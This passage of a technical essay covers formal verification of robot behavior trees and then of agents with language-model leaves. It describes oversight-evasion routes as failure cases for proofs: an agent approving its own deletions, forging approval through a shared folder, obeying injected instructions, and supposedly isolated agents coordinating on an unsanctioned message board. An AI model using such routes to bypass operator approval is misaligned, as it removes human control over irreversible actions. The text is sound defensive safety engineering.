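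Even knowing the library is not enough, because its nodes change between versions. A user reported on the library's GitHub page that `ReactiveSequence` in version 3.8 could not always halt a running child when an earlier child went from success to running. This happens in Ingrand's tree when the battery drops from good to low during the survey. The Battery branch starts a flight to the charging station, and Mission has to stop the survey flight. With the bug, both flights would remain active. Version 4 already had a fix, and the developers added one to 3.8 in May 2024. By then, version 4.3.8 had changed the reactive nodes again to make them "behave more similarly to 3.8", according to release notes published by ROS, a large open-source collection of robot software.

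A verification result should therefore name the library, its version and the memory setting of each control node. BehaVerify and Ingrand's tool both generate the robot's program from the verified model, so no person has to translate the names, but a later update to the library could still change what the generated code does.

### Leaves that depend on each other's data

The structure of a tree shows which leaf may run after which, but not which leaf depends on another's results. For example, if one leaf estimates the position of a box and another in a distant branch uses that estimate to grasp the box, the first has to run before the second in every possible execution, but no line in the diagram connects them.

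A model checker could find a leaf that reads a variable too early, but only if someone specifies a property that rules this out. In BehaVerify's model of the drunken drone, every variable has a starting value, so a leaf that reads too early gets that value and the run continues normally. To catch the error, an engineer has to add a value such as "not yet measured" and a property that no leaf ever uses it, for every shared variable.

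Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, automated this chore. The designer lists which data each leaf produces and requires. For every requirement, a program then creates a planning problem, of the kind that AI planners normally solve to find a series of actions that achieves a goal. Here the goal is the failure itself. If leaf $n$ requires data $x$, the planner looks for a way to reach a state in which

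$$\textit{available}(x) = \text{false} \quad\text{and}\quad \textit{state}(n) = \text{running}.$$

The planner's actions are the steps of the tree's execution, in which a leaf starts, succeeds or fails, and a sequence or fallback node responds according to its rules. A plan that reaches the goal is a trace of how the bug occurs and the leaf ends up without its data. If no such plan exists, the leaf always has its data.

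In one of their examples, a fallback has three branches. Leaf a2 in the first branch produces $x$, which leaf a6 at the start of the third branch needs. In the planner's short solution, the leaf before a2 fails, so the first branch fails without running a2. The second branch also fails, and the fallback starts a6 without $x$. This is a typical place for such a bug because designers put recovery behavior in a fallback's later branches, which run only when the earlier ones have failed.

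The same method can also check rules about order. If a robot must initialize a sensor before using it, the designer declares that initialization produces an imaginary data item and that every leaf using the sensor requires that item. For parallel nodes, the program assumes the worst order, in which the leaf that needs the data runs before the one that produces it.

The method is fast because each problem concerns a single requirement. If a subtree contains neither the leaf in question nor a producer of its data, only its success or failure matters, so the program replaces it with one leaf that may succeed or fail. In the example, the program replaces two leaves in the second branch and the node above them with one leaf.

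Köckemann and colleagues tried the test on trees from Magazino, a German company whose robots pick items from warehouse shelves. It found a few minor cases of missing input, which was all they had expected, because several hundred robots had been using these trees every day. They report that before trees have had that much use, similar bugs often get into deployed robots and stay hidden for days or even weeks, because they sit in branches that run only in exceptional situations. When a robot hits one, it has to stop executing its tree. The paper gives no count of such incidents, but two of its five authors worked at Magazino and were in a position to know about them.

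The test can also raise a false alarm, as one Magazino example shows. In a fragment of a larger tree, an early failure could skip the leaf that produced an input for several other leaves. The fault cannot occur in the full tree, because a part outside the fragment supplies the missing input. Engineers who test subtrees separately therefore have to state what the rest of the tree provides.

To see how the test scales, Köckemann and colleagues generated random trees up to ten levels deep, the largest with 3,463 nodes. The test took less than a second on almost all of them, whether or not they contained a violation. These trees were easier than real ones in that each had only one leaf that required data and at most three that produced it. A tree with 200 requirements needs 200 runs, which would still take only minutes. In a sample of Magazino's own trees, about a third of the control nodes were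 of types that the test did not yet cover, though the paper describes these as slight variations.

The test checks only that data exists, so it can pass when the data is wrong. A position estimate from ten minutes ago counts as available unless the designer models its expiry. Colledanchise and Natale describe a related problem in large trees, where two subtrees written as self-contained units may use the same blackboard entry and overwrite each other's values in a way that is hard to trace. A check for missing data would still pass, because the entry contains a value. Some libraries limit which nodes can access an entry, which prevents most of these collisions.

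### What can happen during a tick

In BehaVerify's models, leaves return immediately and the world changes only between ticks. On a robot, a tick takes time, and the world can change before it finishes.

Suppose a drone should survey while its battery is at 20 percent or more, and otherwise land:

```
Root (fallback)
├── sequence
│   ├── condition: battery at 20 percent or more
│   └── action: survey
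└── sequence
    ├── condition: battery below 20 percent
    └── action: land
```

In the model, exactly one condition is true in each tick, so a checker will prove that the drone always either surveys or lands. But real battery readings fluctuate. If the first condition reads 19 percent and the second reads 20 a few milliseconds later, both fail, and so does the root. In Ingrand's engine, the root stops ticking when its child fails, so one such mismatch would end the program in mid-flight. The fix is to read the sensor once at the start of each tick and have both conditions use the stored value. The assumption then holds for the conditions, but the drone acts on a slightly old reading.

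Slow leaves cause a different problem because a parent waits for its child to return. A leaf that takes two seconds holds up the entire tree, including the conditions that are supposed to interrupt it. A drone flying at 5 meters per second would cover 10 meters in that time without checking any conditions. Programmers avoid this by running long actions in a separate thread and having the leaf return "running", but then the robot moves while the tree is being traversed, and the tree needs a way to stop it.

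Actions also take time to stop. *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (2021) describes actions that run in short slices, which the tree cannot interrupt, and recommends slices of about 100 milliseconds and 20 ticks per second. An obstacle that appears just after a tick may then go unnoticed for 50 milliseconds, and the action may run for another 100. At 2 meters per second, the robot would travel 30 centimeters before it begins to brake. Some actions also need time to end safely. Colledanchise and Natale give the example of a two-legged robot, which has to put both feet on the ground when it aborts a walk. A model in which actions simply stop leaves out this step.

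The order of events within a tick can also cause failures. When a child of a reactive sequence returns running, the sequence halts any later child that is still running. Ghiorzi and colleagues point out that the sequence does this only after ticking the earlier child, so two actions may briefly run at once. Ingrand's drone would start flying to the charging station before it stopped flying the survey route. If both commands go to the same flight controller, the late "stop" might cancel the new flight as well as the old one, depending on how the controller handles it. A model that records only the state after each tick omits this overlap. Ghiorzi and colleagues would like the rules of behavior trees to include a safeguard, because programmers otherwise have to handle each case in the code of the leaves.

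Nobody seems to have published figures on how often such timing faults affect deployed robots, or even remarks comparable to Magazino's about missing data. The argument for taking these faults seriously is based on how the engines work.

Tools that represent time explicitly can relax the assumptions, but the user has to choose how time passes. BT2Fiacre can count one unit of time for the root alone, for each leaf, or for every node. Ingrand's proof of a landing deadline uses the last option. To turn that deadline into a guarantee in seconds, an engineer would have to measure how long the real nodes take, and the guarantee would hold only while no node exceeded its limit.

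### A rover in a storm and a moving train

Sometimes the checker finds that a property does not hold, and the designer learns this before the tree runs. Two small examples have become standard in this literature. Biggar and Zamani introduced them, *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* reused them, and Ingrand and, separately, Serbinowska and colleagues modeled them again with their own tools.

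One example is a Mars rover that unfolds solar panels to charge its battery and should fold them and hibernate during a storm. Serbinowska and colleagues found that a storm does not always lead to successful hibernation, because low power takes priority over hibernation. Ingrand used his tool to check directly whether the panels could be unfolded in a storm, and found a state in which they are. Each branch is sensible by itself, but the designer had apparently not considered a storm and a low battery at the same time.

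Swapping the two priorities would satisfy the rule about storms, but a rover that hibernates with its panels folded cannot recharge, and a long storm might drain its battery. Given the counterexample, the designer has to decide whether the mission should risk the panels or the battery. The designer could instead make the rover charge earlier so that the two needs seldom coincide, but the original rule would still be false in the model unless the designer could also bound the length of a storm.

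In the train example, the speed $v$ must be zero whenever either of two flags, $s$ and $d$, is set:

$$(s \Rightarrow v = 0) \land (d \Rightarrow v = 0)$$

The tools agree that this formula is false. Ingrand describes the case as a train that moves while a door is open, but Serbinowska and colleagues trace the violation to the tree never resetting $s$, so the flag remains set after the train has legitimately started moving. The formula joins two rules and is false if either is violated, so the verdict alone does not show whether the train can move when it should stand still. An engineer would do better to check the rules separately, correct the flag, and run the check again to see whether the train is safe.

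## Which proofs survive a language-model leaf

The survey drone, the rover and the train all broke their rules with ordinary code in the leaves. A language-model leaf adds output that nobody can predict, but many properties of the tree can still be formally proved. The drunken drone's NextAct already picks directions without any pattern, and the proof that the drone stays on the grid covers everything NextAct could do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, says that the stochastic nature of language models breaks classical assumptions, but it breaks none that these proofs need.

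### A leaf that may answer anything

Suppose a language model takes over from NextAct, and the surrounding program accepts only the four direction words. The engineer leaves the formal model as it was, so that the leaf may write any of the four words at any tick. Call this model $M$, and call the actual agent, language model included, $A$. If $P$ is the set of traces that satisfy some LTL property, the argument fits on one line:

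$$\mathrm{Tr}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(M) \subseteq P .$$

When the model checker reports that $M$ has the property, it establishes the inclusion on the right. The inclusion on the left means that every run of the agent is also a trace of $M$. If both inclusions hold, every run of the agent has the property.

The engineer has to justify the inclusion on the left, and can do so by induction on the number of ticks. The agent begins in one of the model's starting states. Suppose its run still matches a trace of the model after $k$ ticks. On the next tick, the ordinary nodes do what the model says they do. If control reaches the language-model leaf, the leaf returns a value from the list, and the model has a branch for each of those values. The environment then changes in one of the ways the model allows. The run therefore still matches after $k+1$ ticks, and so after any number of ticks.

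The proofs that survive do not depend on how the leaf arrives at its answer. They hold whether the language model follows its prompt, chooses at random, misreads the situation, or obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, and they still hold if the developer replaces the model halfway through the mission. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It treats the language model as an adversary that can choose any tool call its interface permits, and leaves the model's weights and training out of the proof.

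The agent's real state contains much more than the six variables in $M$, such as the whole conversation so far, but omitting this detail does not invalidate proofs about all runs. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes the general technique of grouping many detailed states into one and allowing a step from one group to another whenever any state in the first has a step to any state in the second. Grouping can add runs but cannot remove any, so a property that holds for all runs of the coarse model also holds for all runs of the detailed system.

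This method can give false alarms, as can the arbitrary leaves in Ingrand's tool. If a property fails in $M$, the engineer learns only that the tree does not enforce it. The agent may still have the property because the language model happens to behave well, but this method cannot show that.

### Possible paths and eventual success

Because the argument is about all runs, it does not cover claims that some particular run exists. Piribauer and Zschuppe illustrate this with a number $x$ that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step. It cannot be 0 after exactly three steps, because three steps always leave it odd. Grouping all the positive values into a single state gives a coarser model, which can go from 0 to "positive", stay there for a step, and return to 0. In that model, $x$ can be 0 after three steps. An extra run like this can make a false claim of possibility come out true,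 but it cannot do the same for a false claim that something never happens. In general, the only CTL formulas that carry over are those that quantify over all paths and never over some path.

The engineer therefore has to check $AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$ again whenever a particular controller replaces NextAct. The engineer can put an ordinary controller's code into the formal model, but a language model that might never output "west" has no comparable code.

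A branch can be closed even when a language model samples its output and gives every token some probability, because most software discards improbable tokens before it draws. A system that always takes the highest-scoring answer, as Wake and Wagle's does, leaves only one branch open. Even if the branch that turns the drone west is open, an engineer would not say that the drone can reach its goal when the chance of taking that branch is one in a billion.

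Liveness fails for a different reason. A proof of $AG\,AF\,\textit{home}$ would carry over to the agent, but the endless north-south run makes the formula false in $M$. Any liveness property whose good event depends on the leaf choosing well is also false in $M$. If the tree brings about the event by itself, the property can still hold in $M$.

### No deletion without approval

For example, an agent might tidy a disk by looking through three files, A, B and C, and proposing which to delete. It must not delete a file without its operator's approval.

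```
Maintain (fallback)
├── Cleanup (sequence)
│   ├── Approved (condition: is a file proposed, and is it the approved one?)
│   └── Delete (action: delete the proposed file, then clear both entries)
└── Review (sequence)
    ├── Inspect (language model: read the files and write a note)
    └── Propose (language model: write A, B, C or none)
```

Propose writes its answer to a blackboard entry called `proposed`. When the operator approves a file, a separate console program writes the file's name to another entry, `approved`, between ticks. The formal model also has an environment variable, *granted*, which is the set of files that the operator really has approved. No node of the tree can change it. For every file $f$, the rule is

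$$G\,(\textit{delete}_f \Rightarrow f \in \textit{granted}),$$

where $\textit{delete}_f$ means that the agent deletes $f$ during the tick, and *granted* has its value from the start of the tick.

A model checker would check this almost at once, since `proposed`, `approved` and *granted* have only 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 combinations of values. The proof is also short enough to do by hand, using the invariant that `approved` contains either "none" or a file in *granted*. The invariant is true at the start because `approved` contains "none". Only the console and Delete write to `approved`. The console writes a file's name only when the operator has just approved that file, and Delete writes "none", so the invariant stays true. Delete runs only if Approved has succeeded, which means that the file about to be deleted is the one in `approved`. By the invariant, the operator has approved that file. No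 step of this proof depends on which files the language model proposes or in what order.

Inspect's note can be any length, and properties of a tree with unbounded text on its blackboard are in general undecidable. Here the engineer can leave the note out of the formal model, because only Propose reads it and the model already allows Propose to return any answer. No note could therefore lead to a run that the model doesn't include.

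The proof does need two facts about permissions. The language-model leaves cannot write to `approved`, and no leaf except Delete has a tool that deletes. If either is false, the rule can fail within two ticks, before the operator has approved anything:

| Premise removed | Tick 1 | Tick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model leaves cannot write to `approved` | Propose writes A to both `proposed` and `approved` | Approved succeeds, and Delete removes A |
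| Only Delete has a tool that deletes | Inspect removes A while looking through the files | (the rule is already broken) |

A programmer is unlikely to let Propose approve its own proposals on purpose, but it can happen indirectly if the operator answers in a chat and a language-model leaf decides whether the answer means yes. The leaf might then classify "Not until the backup has finished" as a yes and record the approval in `approved`. If the engineer had written the rule about the record instead of the operator, as $G\,(\textit{delete}_f \Rightarrow \textit{approved} = f)$, it would still hold in this case, and the checker would report success for an agent that approves its own deletions.

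Tools without "delete" in their names can also produce the other trace. The compression program gzip normally removes the original file after writing the compressed one. A command that moves a file may overwrite a file that already has the new name. An engineer checking this premise has to examine what each tool can do to the disk.

The formal model also assumes that nothing changes between when Approved checks the file and when Delete removes it. If Propose runs in a background thread and writes "B" in that interval, the tree deletes B even though the approval was for A. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a similar example with two agents and a budget of $100,000. One agent can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each has access to only its own part of the state, so both may spend at the same time and exceed the budget by $5,000.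 In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and a single component with access to the whole state decides on them. He proves that this design preserves the declared invariants whatever the agents propose, and he leaves liveness to other work.

A simpler fix for the file agent is to have Delete remove the file named in `approved` and ignore `proposed`. The condition before it then only has to check that `approved` contains a name. This change also makes a liveness property hold, namely that the agent eventually deletes every approved file. In the original tree, the operator may approve A just after Propose has moved on to B. If Propose then proposes B forever, the agent never deletes A. In the new tree, the agent deletes A on the next tick whatever the language model proposes, provided that the operator approves one file at a time and the deletion works.

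A liveness proof also assumes that there will be a next tick. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) calls this assumption progress, meaning that a system that can take a step eventually takes one. According to the paper, no interesting liveness property holds without progress, and people often leave it unstated because ordinary programs almost always satisfy it. But a call to a language model over a network can hang, so the programmer has to add a time limit after which the leaf returns failure.

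### Two neural networks on a grid

To prove more than the tree enforces, an engineer has to include information about the leaf's behavior in the formal model. Serbinowska and colleagues did this for small neural networks. They reduced the drone tree's grid to 10 by 10 cells with 22 obstacles and used a network instead of a conventional path-finding algorithm to choose the moves. The network's input is four numbers, the coordinates of the drone and of the goal, and its output is one of the four directions or no move.

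The network takes four numbers with ten possible values each, so it has only 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify runs the network on every input and gives nuXmv the outputs as a table. The formal model contains this table instead of the network's 1,000 neurons. The verdicts are exact because the table is complete.

Serbinowska and colleagues trained two such networks. One reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data and the other 99.95 percent. The checker proved for both that the drone never enters an obstacle, which took about a second each. The other property was that the drone always reaches its goal unless the goal lies inside an obstacle:

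$$AG\,(AF\,\textit{home} \,\lor\, \textit{goal in an obstacle}).$$

This was true for the perfect network and false for the other. In the counterexample, the drone stops on its way and never arrives.

On 10,000 inputs, an accuracy of 99.95 percent would mean five wrong answers, and a single one can leave the drone stuck forever. If the network wrongly answers "no move", the drone and the goal are in the same places at the next tick, so the network receives the same four numbers and gives the same answer. An average over all inputs does not reveal this, because the stuck drone meets the same bad input at every tick.

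That both networks avoided the obstacles is a fact about those two networks. An earlier paper by the same group, *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025), shows two other imperfect networks, one of which steers the drone into an obstacle while the other gets it stuck. A leaf that may answer anything could do either:

| Property | Any leaf that picks a listed move | Network with 99.95% accuracy | Network with 100% accuracy |
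|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stays on the grid | true | true | true |
| The drone never enters an obstacle | false | true | true |
| The drone always reaches a goal outside the obstacles | false | false | true |

The drone stays on the grid in every column because the environment's rules stop it at the edge. The other results in the table depend on the moves the leaf picks. To prove obstacle avoidance for any leaf, the programmer would have to add a check to the tree that blocks moves into obstacles.

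The computation the table requires depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the size of the network. In the 2025 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues also tried a larger grid with 6,250,000 combinations of drone and goal. They proved obstacle avoidance in about 30 seconds but gave up on proving the goal property after an hour.

No computer could fill in the table for a language model that reads free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible prompts of two tokens and about 3 × 10²³ of five, and real prompts often run to thousands. Testing a sample of prompts does not help with the proof, because an untested prompt might stop the drone.

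An engineer could still build the table for a language model with a limited set of possible prompts. If the prompt is a fixed sentence into which the program inserts the four coordinates, there are again only 10,000 prompts. At an eighth of a second each, the speed Wake and Wagle reached, a computer could go through them in about 21 minutes. The software would have to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, and the engineer would have to rebuild the table after every change to the model or the wording. The table is no longer possible if the prompt includes open-ended input such as messages from the operator, a web page or a log of earlier ticks.

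For large networks, the 2025 paper suggests using a specialized tool to prove that the network's output always meets some condition, and then giving the model checker only that condition. Such tools work only on networks far smaller than a language model. With a language model, the programmer can instead enforce a condition with a program that rejects every answer that violates it.

### Where a run can leave the model

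All of this requires the agent's runs to be traces of the formal model. NextAct meets that requirement because its code can write only the four words. A language-model leaf can violate it through its output, the text it writes to the blackboard, its tools, or its interaction with other leaves.

A language model produces text, and nothing prevents it from inventing a fifth direction. The program around it has to close the set of outputs. Metere does this for tool calls with a filter between the language model and the computer:

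$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{cap}(y) & \text{if } \mathrm{cap}(y) \in D, \\ \bot & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the call, $\mathrm{cap}(y)$ is the permission it needs, $D$ is the set of permissions the skill has declared, and $\bot$ means the filter refuses the call. Whatever the language model writes, the filter has only $|D| + 1$ possible results. With ten declared permissions, there are 11⁸ or about 214 million sequences of eight calls, which Metere considers few enough to search exhaustively. The formal model must include refusal, because a tree may respond badly to it. The filter cannot make the language model act, so it does not help prove liveness.

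The blackboard has to be finite in the formal model. The engineer could leave Inspect's note out of the model because only a language-model leaf reads it. Leaving it out no longer works if an ordinary node also reads the note, such as a condition that looks for the word "unused" before the agent compresses a file. The engineer can then limit the note to a short list of phrases, or let the condition succeed or fail at any time in the model. The second choice keeps the model finite, but no proof can rely on what the condition found.

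The verification model must also include every side effect that the leaf's permissions allow its tools to have, regardless of the prompt. A tool that renames files in one folder is easy to model. A tool that runs any command under an administrator's account might change any variable, including `approved`, so an accurate model of that leaf would have to allow any change, and almost nothing could be proved from it. Scripts complicate this because one harmless-looking call can start a program that does many things. Metere therefore analyzes the scripts separately, and for the language model he assumes only that the surrounding program can intercept each tool call before it takes effect.

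Finally, the formal model assumes that leaves influence each other only through the blackboard, but two language-model leaves might also share a conversation history or exchange files. Many proofs remain valid in that case. If the formal model already allows Inspect and Propose every possible answer, coordination between them can't produce behavior that the proof doesn't cover, so the file agent's rule still holds. A hidden channel does break the proof if it reaches a program that the formal model treats as reliable. For example, if the approval console reads its input from a folder that Inspect can write to, Inspect can forge an approval without touching the blackboard.

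A hidden channel also defeats designs that rely on independent leaves, such as a rule that two language-model reviewers must agree before a deletion. The checker can still prove that no deletion happens without two votes, but the second vote adds little assurance if one reviewer copies the other. LTL cannot express independence, because no single trace shows whether a vote would have changed if the other reviewer had voted differently. Isolation cannot be assumed either, since METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

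### Whether retrying rescues liveness

A behavior tree runs again at every tick, so a leaf that fails gets another chance. Suppose it has a 0.1 chance of finding the right action at each tick, independently of what happened before. The chance that $n$ ticks all fail is $0.9^n$, so the chance of at least one success in 44 ticks is

$$1 - 0.9^{44} \approx 0.990 .$$

In the long run, success has probability one, but the formula $AF\,\textit{success}$ is still false in the formal model because the model includes a trace of endless failure, which has probability zero. A fairness assumption removes that trace. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that this probabilistic reasoning is essentially the same as assuming strong fairness of transitions, which means that if a transition is enabled infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. A guarantee based on this assumption no longer applies if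 the system does not behave fairly.

The drone with the 99.95 percent network is an example of an unfair system. If an engineer had modeled its network as a leaf that may pick any move and had added the fairness assumption, the model would contain no run in which the drone is stuck forever. The checker could then report that the drone always reaches its goal, even though the actual drone hovers in one place. Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn that careless use of any fairness assumption can produce such false results.

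A leaf that repeats its error will keep failing however many times the tree ticks it. A 10 percent success rate on the first attempt does not show whether this will happen. Each task might have an independent 10 percent chance of success at every attempt, or the leaf might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others. After 44 attempts, the leaf would have solved about 99 percent of the tasks in the first case, but still only 10 percent in the second.

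With real language models, retrying can work well on one task and fail on another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports tests in which models had up to 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. On short additions in base 7, one small model solved 8 percent of the problems at the first attempt and 98 percent within 32. That is slightly better than the 93 percent or so expected if attempts were independent and had the same chance of success on every problem. On longer multiplications in base 7, the same model solved none of the problems in 32 attempts.

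The numbers for agents that write software are less encouraging. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) collects results for three of them. The last column here shows what independent attempts with equal chances would have achieved:

| Agent | Kind of retry | First attempt | All attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | same conversation, 3 attempts | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent | fresh start, 5 attempts | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
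| OpenHands | fresh start, 5 attempts | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

The paper attributes Verdent's result to contamination, meaning that a failed attempt stays in the conversation and makes the next one worse. In its mathematical model, the chance of success falls from 76 percent on the first attempt to 11 percent on each retry. The model fits the data almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the model has one adjustable number and only one remaining result to match. Retries may also succeed less often because the tasks that remain after a failure are harder. The paper gives that explanation for USEagent and OpenHands, which started afresh on each attempt, but we can't separate the two causes for Verdent using its two percentages alone.

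*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), an analysis of how language models explore different solutions, found that once the number of samples is large enough, further sampling rarely solves a new problem. So some of an agent's tasks will probably stay unsolved at any practical number of ticks.

A behavior tree can make repetition worse, because if the leaf fails and nothing on the blackboard changes, the next tick produces the same prompt. A model that always takes the most probable answer will then normally return the same result. The programmer can make a different answer possible by turning on sampling, adding the error message to the prompt, or changing the order of the options, but none of these guarantees a better answer.

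Each retry also gives the leaf another chance to do damage. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one in 44 attempts is 4.3 percent. A drone can usually undo a wrong move on an open grid, but a file agent may be unable to restore a deleted file. The calculation also assumes that the tree detects the first success and stops.

The programmer can still prove a weaker liveness property by limiting the number of attempts. For example, a counter on the blackboard might allow 44 attempts before a fallback passes the task to a person. If every call returns within its time limit and an ordinary node does the counting, the agent will either report success or hand over the task within 44 attempts. This holds for any language model, even one that keeps repeating the same mistake.

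## Guards that contain an untrusted leaf

A leaf that may pick any move can steer the drone into an obstacle, so a proof of obstacle avoidance has to rely on the rest of the tree. Roboticists worked out how to design trees that allow such a proof before anyone put a language model in one. They place a trusted subtree ahead of the untrusted one so that the trusted subtree can take control before anything goes wrong. The main difficulty is deciding how early it must take over.

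### A safety subtree ahead of the task

Colledanchise and Ögren, in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a drone with two subtrees:

```
Drone (sequence)
├── Guarantee altitude above 1000 ft
└── Perform mission
```

The sequence runs the first subtree at every tick. If the drone is high enough, that subtree returns success and the mission continues. If the drone is too low, the subtree makes it climb and returns running, so the sequence does not run the mission. Programmers can rewrite the mission without changing the part that keeps the drone in the air.

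The theory behind this example treats the state $x$ as a point in continuous space, with coordinates such as altitude and speed. One tick under a subtree $T_i$ moves the system from $x$ to $f_i(x)$, and the subtree's return status depends only on $x$. Each subtree therefore has a success region $S_i$, the set of states in which it returns success. A sequence of $T_1$ and $T_2$ behaves like this:

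$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} f_2(x_k) & \text{if } x_k \in S_1, \\ f_1(x_k) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Let $O$ be the obstacle region, which contains the states to avoid, and let $I$ be a set of starting states. Colledanchise and Ögren call $T_1$ *safe* if no run that starts in $I$ under its control ever enters $O$. They call it *safeguarding* with margin $d$ if it is safe, if it always brings the system from $I$ to $S_1$ within a bounded time, and if $I$ surrounds $S_1$ to a depth of $d$:

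$$\{x \notin S_1 : \inf_{s \in S_1} \lVert x - s \rVert \le d\} \subset I .$$

The guard can still return the system to its success region from anywhere in a band around that region. The theorem guarantees that the sequence is safe if $T_1$ is safeguarding with margin $d$ and $T_2$ never moves the system by $d$ or more in one tick.

In the proof, $T_2$ has control only inside $S_1$, which contains no forbidden states. When the system leaves $S_1$, its first state outside is less than $d$ from $S_1$, so it lies in the band $I$. There $T_1$ takes over and keeps the system out of $O$ until it is back in $S_1$. The proof assumes nothing about $T_2$ except the limit on its steps. The argument about a leaf that may answer anything relied on a fixed list of outputs instead of this limit.

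How early the guard must act depends on $d$ and on how much a rescue uses up. Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook gives the example of a robot that must not run out of power. The robot is never more than 100 units from its charging station, and the guard sends it back when the battery is at 20 percent or less. The task uses less than 5 percentage points per tick, so the guard takes over with more than 15 percent left. The trip back uses 0.1 points per unit of distance, or at most 10 points, so the robot arrives with more than 5 percent. If the robot could go 160 units away, the trip back would use 16 points and it might stop on the way. The guarantee therefore depends on the limit on the robot's distance from the station as well as on the 20 percent threshold.

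Once the robot is at the station, the guard does not return success until the battery is full. If it returned success at 21 percent, the robot would set off and turn back almost at once. Roboticists call such rapid switching between controllers "chattering". Chattering does not make the robot unsafe, but it may prevent the robot from ever finishing its task.

The theorem applies only to a sequence without memory. A sequence with memory, like the one in Ingrand's survey drone, would not recheck the guard after it had succeeded once. The theorem also defines $d$ per tick, so a language-model leaf that delays the tick makes $d$ larger, and a guard designed for short ticks acts too late. The programmer has to either let the leaf return running while the model works or give the guard a much wider margin.

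### A neural controller with a time limit

A mission that never did anything would also satisfy this theorem. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, wanted the tree to guarantee that the system reaches its goal as well, even if one of its controllers is an unreliable neural network. Their tree has three levels of priority:

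```
Task (sequence)
├── Safety (fallback)
│   ├── condition: is the state safe?
│   └── emergency controller
├── Progress (fallback)
│   ├── condition: is there time left?
│   └── model-based controller
└── neural controller
```

An engineer has derived the conventional, model-based controller from the equations of motion and proved that it reaches the goal. The neural controller runs only while the state is safe and some time remains. Once its time runs out, the time condition fails at every later tick, and the model-based controller takes the system to the goal. In the worst case, the neural controller makes no progress and delays the system by the length of the time limit.

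Sprague and Ögren prove this under several conditions. The emergency controller must be safeguarding, with a margin larger than any step of the other two controllers. The emergency and model-based controllers must each reach their success regions in bounded time, and the neural controller must have the same goal as the model-based one. Finally, the controllers must not work against each other. If the emergency controller handed back a state from which the model-based controller soon triggered another emergency, the two could alternate forever.

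Their first theorem prevents this by requiring the emergency controller to hand back control in exactly those states from which the model-based controller can finish undisturbed. Sprague and Ögren concede that this is hard to achieve and to verify. Their second theorem uses two boundaries, $S_1'$ and $S_1''$, where $G$ is the set of states from which the model-based controller reaches the goal, including the goal itself:

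$$S_1' \subset G \subset S_1'' .$$

The emergency controller takes over when the state leaves the outer region $S_1''$ and keeps control until the state is inside $S_1'$. The robot that leaves work at 20 percent and returns at 100 percent works the same way. The theorem also requires that the model-based controller not stay forever in the part of the outer region from which it cannot reach the goal.

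They tried the design in simulation on a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They trained a network with three layers of 50 units on 354,918 examples from optimal solutions. Impulse, in the last column, measures the total effort:

| Controller | Time to reach the goal (s) | Impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| Neural network alone | 10.253 | 3.734 |
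| Model-based alone | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| Combined tree | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The tree needs 20 percent more effort than the network alone but only about half as much as the model-based controller. The proof of convergence does not cover the simulation run that shows the emergency controller taking over. The proof sets the safety boundary more than 31 units from the center so that the emergency controller never interrupts the model-based one, but in this run the emergency controller takes over at 4 units.

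Both theorems assume that the conditions read the complete state without error and that the current state determines the next one. In practice, sensor errors and weather reduce the margin. If an altimeter can read 10 meters too high, the guard has to act 10 meters earlier, and if a gust can push the drone down by 3 meters in one tick, $d$ has to include those 3 meters.

The model-based controller is the hardest part to supply for a language-model agent. A developer who had a conventional program that always completed the task would need the language model only to do it faster or more cheaply, and no such program exists for fixing a bug in unfamiliar software. The tree can still hand the task to a person when time runs out but, like a limit on retries, this guarantees only that the attempt ends.

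### When one step is irreversible

A battery drains gradually, which gives the guard time to act. But a single tool call can delete a file, send a message or make a payment, so the forbidden region is one step away from almost every state. No safety margin helps, because a guard that monitors the state detects the damage only after it has happened.

A developer can sometimes add intermediate states back. The file agent could move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, and an ordinary program could empty the folder after 30 days. A guard ahead of the language-model leaf would restore any file in the trash whose removal the operator had not approved. The theorem's proof then works with stages in place of meters. A file has three stages: in its folder, in the trash, and gone. The leaf can move it by only one stage, and the guard moves it back before it reaches the next. This works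 only if the leaf has no tool for emptying the trash. With one, it could move a file to the trash and empty the trash within a single tick, before the guard runs again.

Nobody can put an email in the trash after the recipient has read it. For actions like this, the guard has to check the proposed action instead of the resulting state:

```
Act (sequence)
├── Propose (language model: write a tool call to the blackboard)
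├── Guard (condition: is this call allowed now?)
└── Execute (action: make exactly this call)
```

The safe region also needs a new definition. It becomes a set $K$ of states that contains no forbidden state and in which the agent always has at least one action, possibly waiting, that keeps it in $K$. If $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states to which call $a$ can lead from state $s$, the guard's rule is

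$$\text{allow}(s,a) \iff \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq K .$$

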